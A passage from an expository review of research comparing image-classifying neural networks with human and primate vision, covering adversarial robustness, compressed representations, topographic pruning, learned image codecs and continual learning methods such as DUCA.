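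This is good evidence that adversarial training brings some of a network's features closer to those of the primate brain. It doesn't show that the network as a whole sorts images as a brain does, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) found no improvement in that respect. The study used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the combination of V4 and IT neurons that best separated the two, which gave every image a score for how car-like or plane-like it was. They did the same with a network's units and correlated the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the cars that score as typical, and the cars that are hard to tell from planes, are the same for the monkey's neurons and the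 network.

The two monkeys' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks correlated at 0.69 with one another, so the training had made them more alike. The estimates are rough because they come from two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, but they show no sign that adversarial training made the networks more like monkeys.

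These results can all be true. Gaziv's and Prince's experiments start from an image and test which changes to it matter, while Qian and colleagues examine how whole categories of images are arranged. Adversarial training acts directly only on small changes to an image.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested robust networks on images that adversarial training does not constrain. They made "controversial stimuli", images that two networks confidently place in different categories, so at least one of the networks must disagree with people.

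They used four ImageNet networks that had been through adversarial training at 4/255: two convolutional ones (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Each image came from a search:

1. Choose two networks and give each a different target category from a list of eight. For example, ResNet-101 should see a lion and Swin-L a race car.
2. Start with a random list of numbers and feed it to BigGAN, a program that turns such lists into pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.
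3. Make 22 variants of the list, generate a picture from each and calculate −log p(lion) − log p(race car), where the first probability comes from ResNet-101 and the second from Swin-L.
4. Move the search towards the variants with the lowest totals and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The total is low only when each network is confident in its own category. It is 0.21 when both probabilities are 0.9, and 4.6 when one is 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it. Reznik and colleagues ran it for every pair of networks and every assignment of categories, keeping the three most controversial images each time, for a total of 1,008.

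Controversial images test category boundaries, where a network's answer switches from one category to another. Adversarial training at 4/255 makes the answer constant within a tiny region around each training photograph, but it doesn't directly specify where the boundary should fall in the wide space between, for example, lions and race cars. Controversial images lie in that space, and using BigGAN keeps them object-like. In a 2020 study, Golan and colleagues altered pixels directly to make robust networks disagree, but the resulting images were often unrecognisable, which made people's answers hard to interpret.

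Sixty people then judged the images without a time limit. Each image received ten judgments, in which a person chose between the two target categories and reported how certain they were. People were fairly consistent, as the majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. On the images made to challenge them, the networks matched people's choices 51.3% (ResNet-101), 50.8% (ConvNeXt-L), 49.3% (Swin-L) and 48.6% (ViT-B) of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

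The average of those four figures had to be 50%. The two networks being compared give opposite answers and people have only two options, so every human answer agrees with exactly one network. A single network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, that network agreed with them about 86% to 88% of the time. None of the four came close to that with real people, so none had boundaries noticeably more human-like than the others. When the analysis also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people.

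The results from networks that weren't used to make the images are more informative, because nothing forces their scores towards 50%. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust, more accurate or larger did not agree with people significantly more often.

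The 14-point gap applies to unusual images. Reznik and colleagues selected images that two robust networks classified differently, so the images are probably harder for similar networks than randomly chosen ones would be. They did not select any images on the basis of disagreement among people. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moved the networks' decision boundaries closer to people's or further away. It does show that even one of the most robust networks available can disagree with people on images that people find fairly easy to classify.

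### Larger perturbations that look less human

A network's robustness depends on how large a change must be to fool it, but it also matters which part of the image changes. A perturbation may alter the ears and muzzle that make a dog recognisable, or a patch of grass that people would ignore. Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured both in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Tolerance is the size of the smallest change that alters a network's answer. Alignment is how much that change targets the pixels people find useful for recognising the object.

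As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became harder to fool (higher tolerance), but the changes that did fool them had less to do with what people look at (lower alignment). This fits Fel and colleagues' finding that agreement with human attention maps declined as accuracy rose. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, the more accurate networks also matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match across the 43 ordinary networks.

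Feng and colleagues then tested adversarial training and harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the image regions that people mark as important. Both methods increased tolerance and alignment, but only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy. This is the best evidence in this line of work that human data can improve both robustness and similarity to humans without the usual loss of accuracy.

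The gain in tolerance still needs checking for gradient masking. Tolerance is also hard to compare with leaderboard scores, which measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.

### The current records and what scaling can add

The most robust networks are still adversarially trained. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones as of July 2026. For each dataset, the table lists the most robust network and the best accuracy reached without adversarial training.

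| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Same network, ordinary images (%) | Best ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.0 |

None of the human-inspired defences described earlier has shown comparable accuracy at these budgets under an attack that took the defence into account. But Bunzel estimated that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by an average of about eight points on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table could miss later improvements published elsewhere.

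Making the networks and datasets larger has helped, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which image generators had made to resemble CIFAR-10. With images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

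L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Nothing shrinks E, so it sets a limit on robustness. Poorer images raise both B and E.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation, proportional to N × D, between the network and the dataset. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so four times the computation should go toward roughly twice the weights and twice the images. Earlier record holders had too many weights for their data. Using the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the older network,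 which had 267 million. With more computation, they reached 73.71%. The current CIFAR-10 leader has the same basic architecture and adds a further step after training.

Under the scaling laws, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will plateau near 90% with further growth. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record run used a little over 10^21. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong, and this one assumes the same training method and family of networks. Still, with current methods, adding computation alone is a very inefficient way to close the gap.

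### People are not immune

The plateau may partly reflect a fault in the test. An attack on a very robust network sometimes changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network, first in the attacked versions and then in the originals. On average, the three were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions.

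If these three people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because too few of the raters, who included GPT-4 as well as people, could identify the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

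This supports Fort's objection that some successful attacks also change what people see. The 90% figure is rough, though, because all three raters belonged to the team and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, which makes them easier to spoil. The attacker was also trying to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people resist attacks. An attack designed for a particular person might do more damage, but no one can calculate gradients through a human brain.

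In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations designed with ordinary networks can mislead people, but only when people have little time to look. This suggests that the first moments of human vision share some of an ordinary network's weaknesses and that a longer look corrects them. Extra time helps less against perturbations from robust networks. In Gaziv and colleagues' follow-up experiments, their effect was largely the same whether people saw the images for 100 milliseconds or 800, and some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images remained misleading even with extra time. Guo and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in monkey neurons, so the effect on people probably begins in the visual system and isn't just due to careless answers.

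*Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* (2022) reports that networks are harder to fool on images that people recognise at a glance than on images that take people several seconds, and that defences improve robustness much more on the easy images than on the hard ones. Standard test sets contain mostly easy images, so the records above probably overstate how well those networks would resist attacks on the harder images common outside the laboratory.

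## Compression of representations, networks and images

Adversarial attacks often exploit detail that people ignore, so a network that kept less detail might be harder to fool and need less computation. But compressing representations, compressing networks and compressing image files are separate problems, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. A network might reduce each photograph to ten numbers and still need a billion weights to calculate them.

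### Limited capacity and the cost of errors

People can't store everything they see, so they rely on attention, visual working memory and compressed mental representations that favour what their tasks require. In *Comparing the Visual Representations and Performance of Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Bates conjecture that networks are poor models of human vision partly because they typically lack such adaptations. They also blame training data that lack cues to depth, input from other senses and any connection to an observer's actions and goals. Their argument is a reason to try capacity limits in networks, but it isn't evidence that such limits help.

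Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the trade-off between storage and accuracy. Let x be an image or object, x̂ its stored version, and d(x, x̂) the cost of the difference between them. The fewest bits that keep the average cost at or below a tolerated level D are

R(D) = min I(x; x̂) subject to average d(x, x̂) ≤ D

where I(x; x̂) is the number of bits that the stored version provides about the original, and the minimum runs over all ways of storing it.

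Suppose a person sees four breeds of dog and four kinds of cup, all equally often. Remembering exactly which one appeared takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the task is only to tell dogs from cups, confusing two breeds is not an error, so 1 bit is enough. If the person may also be wrong one time in ten, the minimum falls to 1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits per object, averaged over a long series.

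Most of the compression comes from the choice of the distortion measure d, which determines which errors matter. Human knowledge could therefore guide compression by supplying d, but a poor choice discards useful information, as the naive map fitted to the THINGS judgments did.

### How many dimensions the visual cortex uses

The 66 dimensions of the THINGS judgments describe how people compare objects, not everything that visual cortex encodes. They therefore don't show that the brain reduces each image to a few numbers, although its limited capacity might suggest this.

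Neuroscientists can study the question with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of activity along which responses to different images vary most, then the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these patterns, in descending order (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, ...), form the spectrum.

Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals saw 2,800 photographs. As Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) recount in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, the variance of the nth principal component of the responses followed a power law, λₙ ∝ n^−α, with α close to 1. If α is exactly 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance and the hundredth has a hundredth.

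The exponent makes a large difference to how widely activity spreads. A common measure of the effective number of dimensions is

(Σ λₙ)² / Σ λₙ²

With 10,000 components, this gives 10,000 if all the variances are equal, about 58 if they fall as 1/n, and 2.5 if they fall as 1/n².

Equal variances would let the neurons carry the most information, because each would encode something different. But later components tend to encode finer features, and if they vary too much, a tiny change in the image can cause a large change in the response. Stringer and colleagues proved that, for a very large population of neurons and images that vary in d independent ways, the response can be smooth only if the spectrum falls faster than n^−(1 + 2/d). For d = 4 the limiting exponent is 1.5, and for d = 200 it is 1.01. Photographs vary in very many ways, so the mouse's code seemed to be about as high-dimensional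 as a smooth code can be.

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) used simulated recordings to show that the original method tends to underestimate the exponent. When they reanalysed the mouse data with a new method, the spectrum fell slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than 1/n. The first ten components held about 30% of the variance, roughly the same share as in an exact 1/n spectrum with 10,000 components, so the steeper tail is better evidence of a more compressed code. In the published version (2025), they conclude that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

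*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the same recordings with a method that can detect low-dimensional structure even when it is curved, and still estimated that the code has about 150 dimensions. The estimate fell to about 15 for a random subset of 32 images, so it depends partly on how many images the animal sees.

Human visual cortex also seems to use many dimensions. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. They found components of the brain responses using some of the images and measured the components' variance on others, counting only variation that recurred when the person saw the same image again. The variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, and different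 people shared many of those dimensions.

The exponent was about 1.6, but it can't be compared with the mouse exponent because the two studies used different statistical methods. The spectrum may also not be specific to vision, since a frontal region had a signal that was about ten times weaker but declined in a similar way.

### Imposing the brain's spectrum on networks

If a slowly falling spectrum makes a code fragile, networks that are easy to attack should have one. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two ResNets. The adversarially trained versions had slightly higher exponents in every layer, but these were still well below 1, while the exponent in recordings from 166 monkey V1 neurons was close to 1. The networks therefore gave more weight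 to fine detail than the monkey neurons did, and adversarial training only slightly reduced the difference.

Nassar and colleagues tested the causal claim by adding a penalty to the training loss:

(β/N) Σ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ]

Here N is the number of units in the layer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and γₙ is a target variance that falls as 1/n. The sum starts at the tenth component because the mouse spectrum followed the power law from about there. The second term adds an extra penalty when the spectrum falls too slowly. A variance 50% above its target adds 0.75 to the sum, while one 50% below adds 0.25.

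Nassar and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With one hidden layer, the penalised network was significantly more robust than an ordinary one to a single-step gradient attack and to projected gradient descent with 40 steps. With three hidden layers and no convolution, penalising only the last layer had no effect on robustness, but penalising all three helped. When they forced the middle layer's spectrum to be flat, the network became more fragile, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not restore its robustness.

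An existing method produced more robust networks, although their spectra did not follow 1/n. It penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly reduces the network's sensitivity to small changes in the image. The brain-like spectrum was therefore not necessary for robustness, and it was not the most effective way to get it.

Nassar and colleagues tested only an exponent of 1. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, varied the exponent by penalising its distance from a chosen target. Networks without convolution were most robust on MNIST at exponents of about 2 to 3. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was also most robust at about 3, though it classified ordinary images best at exponents below 1. For a convolutional network on MNIST, no exponent was clearly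 best.

The results of the two studies conflict on the role of compression. The penalty in the first study spread the network's activity over more dimensions than in an ordinary network, while the most robust networks in the second used fewer. A possible explanation is that any such penalty also changes how steeply the loss rises around each image, and that this matters more than the exponent. Neither study rules out gradient masking, because both relied on gradient attacks and used units whose output levels off for large inputs, which can make gradients vanish.

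Weaker evidence comes from networks whose spectra were not constrained during training. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), networks with exponents closer to 1 tended to transfer better to other tasks. Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn well may end up with exponents near 1 even if pushing the exponent towards 1 doesn't improve a network. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compared ordinary training with GAL and links GAL's greater robustness to a spectrum that falls faster in its tail. The training methods differ in other ways too, so the spectrum may be a side effect.

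### Few dimensions nearby, many overall

A representation can have many dimensions overall but only a few within any small region. A wire coiled around a room takes up three dimensions, but an ant on the wire can only walk forwards or backwards. Similarly, photographs of different objects may differ in thousands of ways, while photographs similar to any one of them may differ in only a few.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, measured this local dimension from the distances between an image and its K nearest neighbours in a network's representation. If Tⱼ is the distance to the jth neighbour, the estimate is

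m = 1 / average of log(T_K / Tⱼ)

with the average running over the K − 1 closer neighbours. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1. Distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away.

Yu and colleagues found that, across 51 networks of four architectures, those with lower local dimension classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, resembled the most accurate network more closely and better predicted human brain scans. These relations weakened when they enlarged the neighbourhoods used to measure dimension until the neighbourhoods reflected the whole representation. Networks with more weights or more training images tended to have lower local dimension.

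These are correlations, and size alone could explain several of them, since larger networks are usually more accurate too. For the comparison across architectures, Yu and colleagues also chose the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best earlier, which were 50 neighbours for accuracy and 1,000 for brain similarity. A neighbourhood of 1,000 is not very local. An attacker might have less to exploit if a representation varies in few directions around each image, but the study did not measure resistance to attack.

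### Arranging units as the brain arranges neurons

In visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. This topographic layout keeps connections short and makes neighbours partly redundant. In a network the redundancy might make weights easier to remove. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, tested this with a penalty called TopoLoss:

1. Arrange a layer's units on a flat sheet, with each position holding all the incoming weights of one unit.
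2. Blur the sheet by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original and blurred sheets, which is 1 when they are proportional.
4. Subtract τ times the average similarity from the usual training loss, where τ sets the strength of the effect.

A unit whose weights differ sharply from its neighbours' lowers the similarity, so training makes the weights of neighbouring units more alike. Stronger topography was also associated with fewer effective dimensions, whereas accuracy was not significantly related to dimensionality.

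To test pruning, Deb and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero. TopoNets based on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, lost less performance than ordinary versions of these networks. Zeros save memory only if the file format or hardware skips them, so Deb and colleagues also shrank the sheets. Cutting the topographic layers of the language model by 80% reduced the whole network by 19%, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million weights, with little loss of performance when topography was strong. Shrinking the sheets of convolutional networks destroyed their performance.

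The layout that produces these savings can also reduce accuracy. A TopoNet version of ResNet-18 with the strongest penalty was 25% less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network. A ResNet-50 with a weak penalty did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, which has fewer than half as many weights, so an engineer who wants a small vision network would do better to start with the ordinary ResNet-18. The case for using TopoNets is stronger in language models, because the smaller TopoNets matched their ordinary counterpart on a grammar test.

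Some researchers have improved accuracy by penalising units that duplicate one another, as Truong and Hasson (2025) note in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*. Truong and Hasson trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a layer of 121 units in an 11 by 11 grid, making neighbouring units similar in either their incoming weights or their activities. The version with similar weights tolerated noise in the images and in the network's own weights better than the activity version and an ordinary network did.

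TopoNets have sparse weights, which is different from the sparse activity of a brain, where few neurons respond strongly at any moment. A network with mostly zero weights can still activate every unit for every image.

### Pruning with human judgments, and pruning under attack

Researchers can also use human data to choose which parts of a network to remove. In *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Truong (2026) calculated how much each feature map (the responses of one filter across the image) contributes to the network's agreement with people's similarity judgments. Removing the maps that contributed least improved predictions of judgments not used in the selection. In rate-distortion terms, human similarity judgments define the distortion function d. A related method, CRISP, removes redundant maps while either preserving the full network's similarity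 structure or moving it towards a target such as human judgments.

Pruning gives a smaller, better model of how people compare objects in a particular category. The pruned network doesn't necessarily recognise objects better, because the discarded maps may matter for distinctions that the judgments don't cover.

None of these experiments attacked a pruned network, so the evidence on how pruning affects robust accuracy is indirect. A network that tolerates missing or noisy weights may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law gives a reason to expect pruning to reduce robust accuracy, since larger networks reached lower loss under adversarial training with the same data. But they trained their small networks from scratch, and a pruned network might retain more of the original's robustness. A proper test would prune ordinary, topographic and adversarially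 trained networks to the same size and attack each one.

### Image files that keep what people see

An image codec is a program that turns an image into a small file and back. JPEG, for example, stores fine detail less precisely than coarse detail because people are less sensitive to errors in it. A learned codec replaces such hand-made rules with two networks. An encoder turns the image x into a list of numbers and rounds them, and a decoder rebuilds an approximate image x̂. Training minimises

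L = R + λ · d(x, x̂)

where R is the number of bits in the file and λ sets how much quality matters. This is the rate-distortion trade-off in a form that gradient descent can handle, once the engineers replace the rounding, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth substitute during training.

The choice of d determines how many bits each component of an image gets. For example, an image might have one coarse and one fine component, each with a variance of 16. If a component is normally distributed, the theory gives an average squared error of 16/2^(2b) when it is encoded with b bits. The table compares two ways of dividing 4 bits between the components, assuming that people mind an error in the fine component a tenth as much as the same error in the coarse one.

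| Bits: coarse, fine | Coarse error | Fine error | Total squared error | Error as people see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3, 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.65 |

A codec trained on squared error would choose the even split, while one trained on the human measure would choose the other split, which looks better despite having twice the squared error.

In practice d can be a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. DreamSim is one candidate, but its training images differed in pose, colour and layout, whereas codecs produce smeared textures and blocky edges. Training a codec to score well on d may also exploit the network's errors, like an adversarial attack, and produce flaws that people notice but d misses. The decisive test is therefore to show people the output of two codecs at the same file size and ask which looks closer to the original.

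## Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

Pruning works because a trained network has more weights than it needs. But when the same network learns a new task, training overwrites some of the weights its old skills depend on instead of changing only the spare ones.

A network with two inputs and two weights shows how learning a new task can make a network forget an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task requires the output 2 for the input (1, 1), and training has settled on w₁ = w₂ = 1. The new task requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, only w₁ affects the new error, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 without changing w₂. The output for the old input is now 4 instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone does not lead to them because its error does not depend on w₂.

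### Measuring forgetting

Each time the network finishes learning a new task, researchers test it on every earlier one. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| After training on | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90 | | |
| Cars | 60 | 88 | |
| Flowers | 45 | 70 | 92 |

If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and T is the number of tasks, then

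final average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R(T, j)

forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [best earlier R(i, j) − R(T, j)]

where the second sum leaves out the last task. The final average accuracy here is (45 + 70 + 92)/3 = 69%. Accuracy has dropped by 45 points on birds and 18 on cars, so forgetting is 31.5 points. Many papers report backward transfer instead, which compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after learning each task, and is −31.5 here.

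"Average accuracy" can also mean other things. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) describes averaging every entry in the table, which gives 74%. *TAP* (2026) reports average incremental accuracy alongside the final figure. This measure is the mean of the average accuracies after each stage (90%, 74% and 69%), which is 78%. Both versions include the early stages, when the network has had little to forget.

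A low forgetting score can also be misleading, because a network that learns little has little accuracy to lose. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, a method called A-GEM lost only about one percentage point per task, but it had reached just 51% accuracy on each task to begin with.

The difficulty also depends on what information the network has at test time. In task-incremental learning, the network is given each image's task, so it only chooses among that task's categories. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the categories learned so far. In domain-incremental learning, the categories stay the same but the style of image changes, for instance from photographs to sketches.

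### Two things to borrow from people

Most ideas engineers have taken from people concern memory. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus can also reactivate old experiences, so the neocortex can learn from old and new ones together.

The engineering version is replay, in which the network keeps a few old images in a buffer and mixes them with the new ones. In the two-weight example, training on both inputs together leads to (3, −1).

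Lesort sorts more than 50 methods into four families. The first stores old images, the second trains another network to generate substitutes for them, the third adds new units for each task, and the fourth penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Lesort proves that these penalties can't teach a network to tell apart categories from different tasks, because the network never trains on those categories together. Lesort also observes that most methods combine a fast learner with a slow or stable one, even when their designers weren't trying to copy the brain.

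Far fewer methods draw on how people represent objects. A person who learns what a zebra is does not have to reorganise the category "horse", and recognises both animals in a photograph or a line drawing. If a network's features were as general, it would need to change them less to learn new tasks.

### The Dual Cognitive Architecture

*Dual Cognitive Architecture* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2023) combined the two ideas in a method called DUCA, which trains three copies of ResNet-18 and keeps a buffer of 200 or 500 old images.

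The working network learns from ordinary images. The shape learner, which extends the group's earlier method InBiaseD, learns the same labels from outlines. The program makes each outline by doubling the size of the image and blurring it slightly. It then measures how sharply brightness changes horizontally (a) and vertically (b) at each pixel, calculates √(a² + b²) and shrinks the result to the original size.

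The working network minimises

L = L_task + λ · [ ‖S(x′) − W(x)‖² + ‖M(x) − W(x)‖² ]

L_task covers both new and stored images. W, S and M are the outputs of the working network, the shape learner and the slow memory for an image x, and x′ is its outline. The first squared difference pulls the working network and the shape learner towards the same output. The second applies only to stored images and pulls the working network's output towards the slow memory's. The shape learner has its own corresponding loss.

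The slow memory doesn't learn from images directly. At randomly chosen steps, the program updates its weights θ_M from the working network's weights θ_W:

θ_M ← 0.999 · θ_M + 0.001 · θ_W

Each update moves the memory a thousandth of the way towards the working network, which smooths out sudden changes. Updates happen at one step in ten, so the old weights' share of the memory halves about every 7,000 steps. Training on one CIFAR-10 task takes about 15,600 steps, so averaging alone would not preserve an early task through several later ones, and DUCA still needs its buffer. After training, the program keeps only the memory and discards the other two networks, so the finished model is no larger than an ordinary ResNet-18.

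The table shows final accuracy with a buffer of 200 images. The CIFAR tests are class-incremental, with five tasks each. DN4IL, which Gowda and colleagues built for the study, is domain-incremental. It has 100 categories in six styles, and the model learns them one style at a time: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DN4IL |
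|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| Replay | 44.8 | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| Replay and stored outputs (DER++) | 64.9 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| Replay and two slow memories (CLS-ER) | 66.2 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| DUCA | 70.0 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| All tasks at once | 92.2 | 70.6 | 59.9 |

A network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.6% on CIFAR-10, about what it would get by recognising only the two newest categories. When told which task each image came from, it scored 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

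DUCA did best in every column, but the large gains that Gowda and colleagues report are relative. Their "~50%" gain over DER++ on CIFAR-100 is 16 percentage points. DUCA beat CLS-ER, which uses the same buffer and has no shape learner, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. It remained far below a network trained on all tasks at once, and the gap widened with longer task sequences. With 500 stored images, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from about 53% with five tasks to 34% with twenty.

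DUCA retained old tasks better than plain replay but was slower to learn new ones. After training on all six DN4IL styles with 500 stored images, it still classified 55% of the photographs correctly, compared with 28% for plain replay. On the quick drawings, which came last, DUCA scored 61% and plain replay 71%. Gowda and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the memory's infrequent updates.

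### How much shape contributes

Gowda and colleagues removed parts of DUCA to see what each one added, again with 200 stored images.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | DN4IL |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 44.8 | 26.6 |
| Replay and shape learner | 64.6 | 37.3 |
| Replay and slow memory | 69.2 | 39.8 |
| Replay, slow memory and shape learner | 70.0 | 44.2 |

Adding a shape learner to plain replay seems to help a lot. Once the slow memory is present, though, the shape learner adds only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, less than the variation between training runs (1.1 to 1.5 points). On DN4IL it adds 4.5 points, well beyond that variation. The sketches and quick drawings in DN4IL consist mostly of outlines, so a network that has learned outlines from photographs can learn them more easily, whereas CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and contain little clear shape.

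Most of DUCA's resistance to forgetting therefore comes from the memory system. The 4.5-point gain on DN4IL may not come entirely from shape either, because two networks that learn from each other's outputs can both improve even if they see the same kind of image. The study has no version in which the second network receives ordinary photographs, so it is hard to separate the effect of shape from the effect of training two networks together.

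How shape information enters training also matters. When Gowda and colleagues added outlines to a single network's training images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 21.4% to 19.5% with plain replay and from 29.6% to 24.4% with DER++, but accuracy on DN4IL rose by one or two points.

### Guidance from human gaze

Another human signal is where people look. In *Selective Attention-based Modulation for Continual Learning* (2024), Bellitto, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues trained one network to predict which parts of an image people look at, and used it to guide a second network that classifies images. The two networks have the same architecture, and the method multiplies the classifier's features by the gaze network's features before each of five stages. If a unit in the gaze network outputs zero, the matching feature in the classifier also becomes zero.

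The classifier forgot earlier tasks as new ones were added, but the gaze network kept its accuracy and improved slightly. People tend to look at the same sorts of things whatever the categories are, so gaze prediction hardly changes from one task to the next. The method therefore uses the gaze network to stabilize the classifier.

The network was trained on 100 ImageNet categories, split into 20 successive tasks, and saw each image only once. With 1,000 stored images, the gaze signal raised the accuracy of the replay method ER-ACE from 20.9% to 27.5%. The signal also made the network rely less on accidental patterns in the training images. When Bellitto and colleagues brightened those images by a different amount for each category, ER-ACE's accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 50% to 28%, but it was 44% with the gaze signal.

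The comparison is fairer than DUCA's in one respect, because it shows that having a second network doesn't explain the whole benefit. Bellitto and colleagues gained eight points by using the gaze network instead of its closest rival, a second network that learns without labels. But ordinary pretraining helped much more than gaze did. Starting ER-ACE from a network trained to classify 100 other ImageNet categories raised its accuracy to 42.3%, and adding the gaze signal raised it to 46.6%. The gaze targets came from an existing program that predicts where people look, so the method used human data only indirectly.

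### Forgetting as an accidental attack

A random change to a large network's weights usually does little damage, but training on a new task can ruin an old skill within a few steps. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to the direction of the weight change.

In the two-weight example, the old loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². From the weights (1, 1), moving in the direction (1, 1) raises it quickly, and moving in the direction (1, −1) leaves it at zero. A large network also has a few very sensitive directions and a great many harmless ones. If Δ is the change in the weights, the increase in the old loss is approximately

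½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · c

where c is the average curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply it bends upwards, over all directions. The number α compares the curvature along Δ with that average, so it is about 1 for a random change. In the example, the new task changes the weights by (2, 0), so ‖Δ‖² = 4. The curvature is 4 in the sensitive direction and 0 in the harmless one, so c = 2. The change lies halfway between the two directions, so α = 1, and the formula gives 4. That matches the actual loss, (4 − 2)².

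In real networks, α was around 1,000, and nearly 10% of the new task's update fell in the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive. Peng and colleagues found this in a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a third architecture. It held even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

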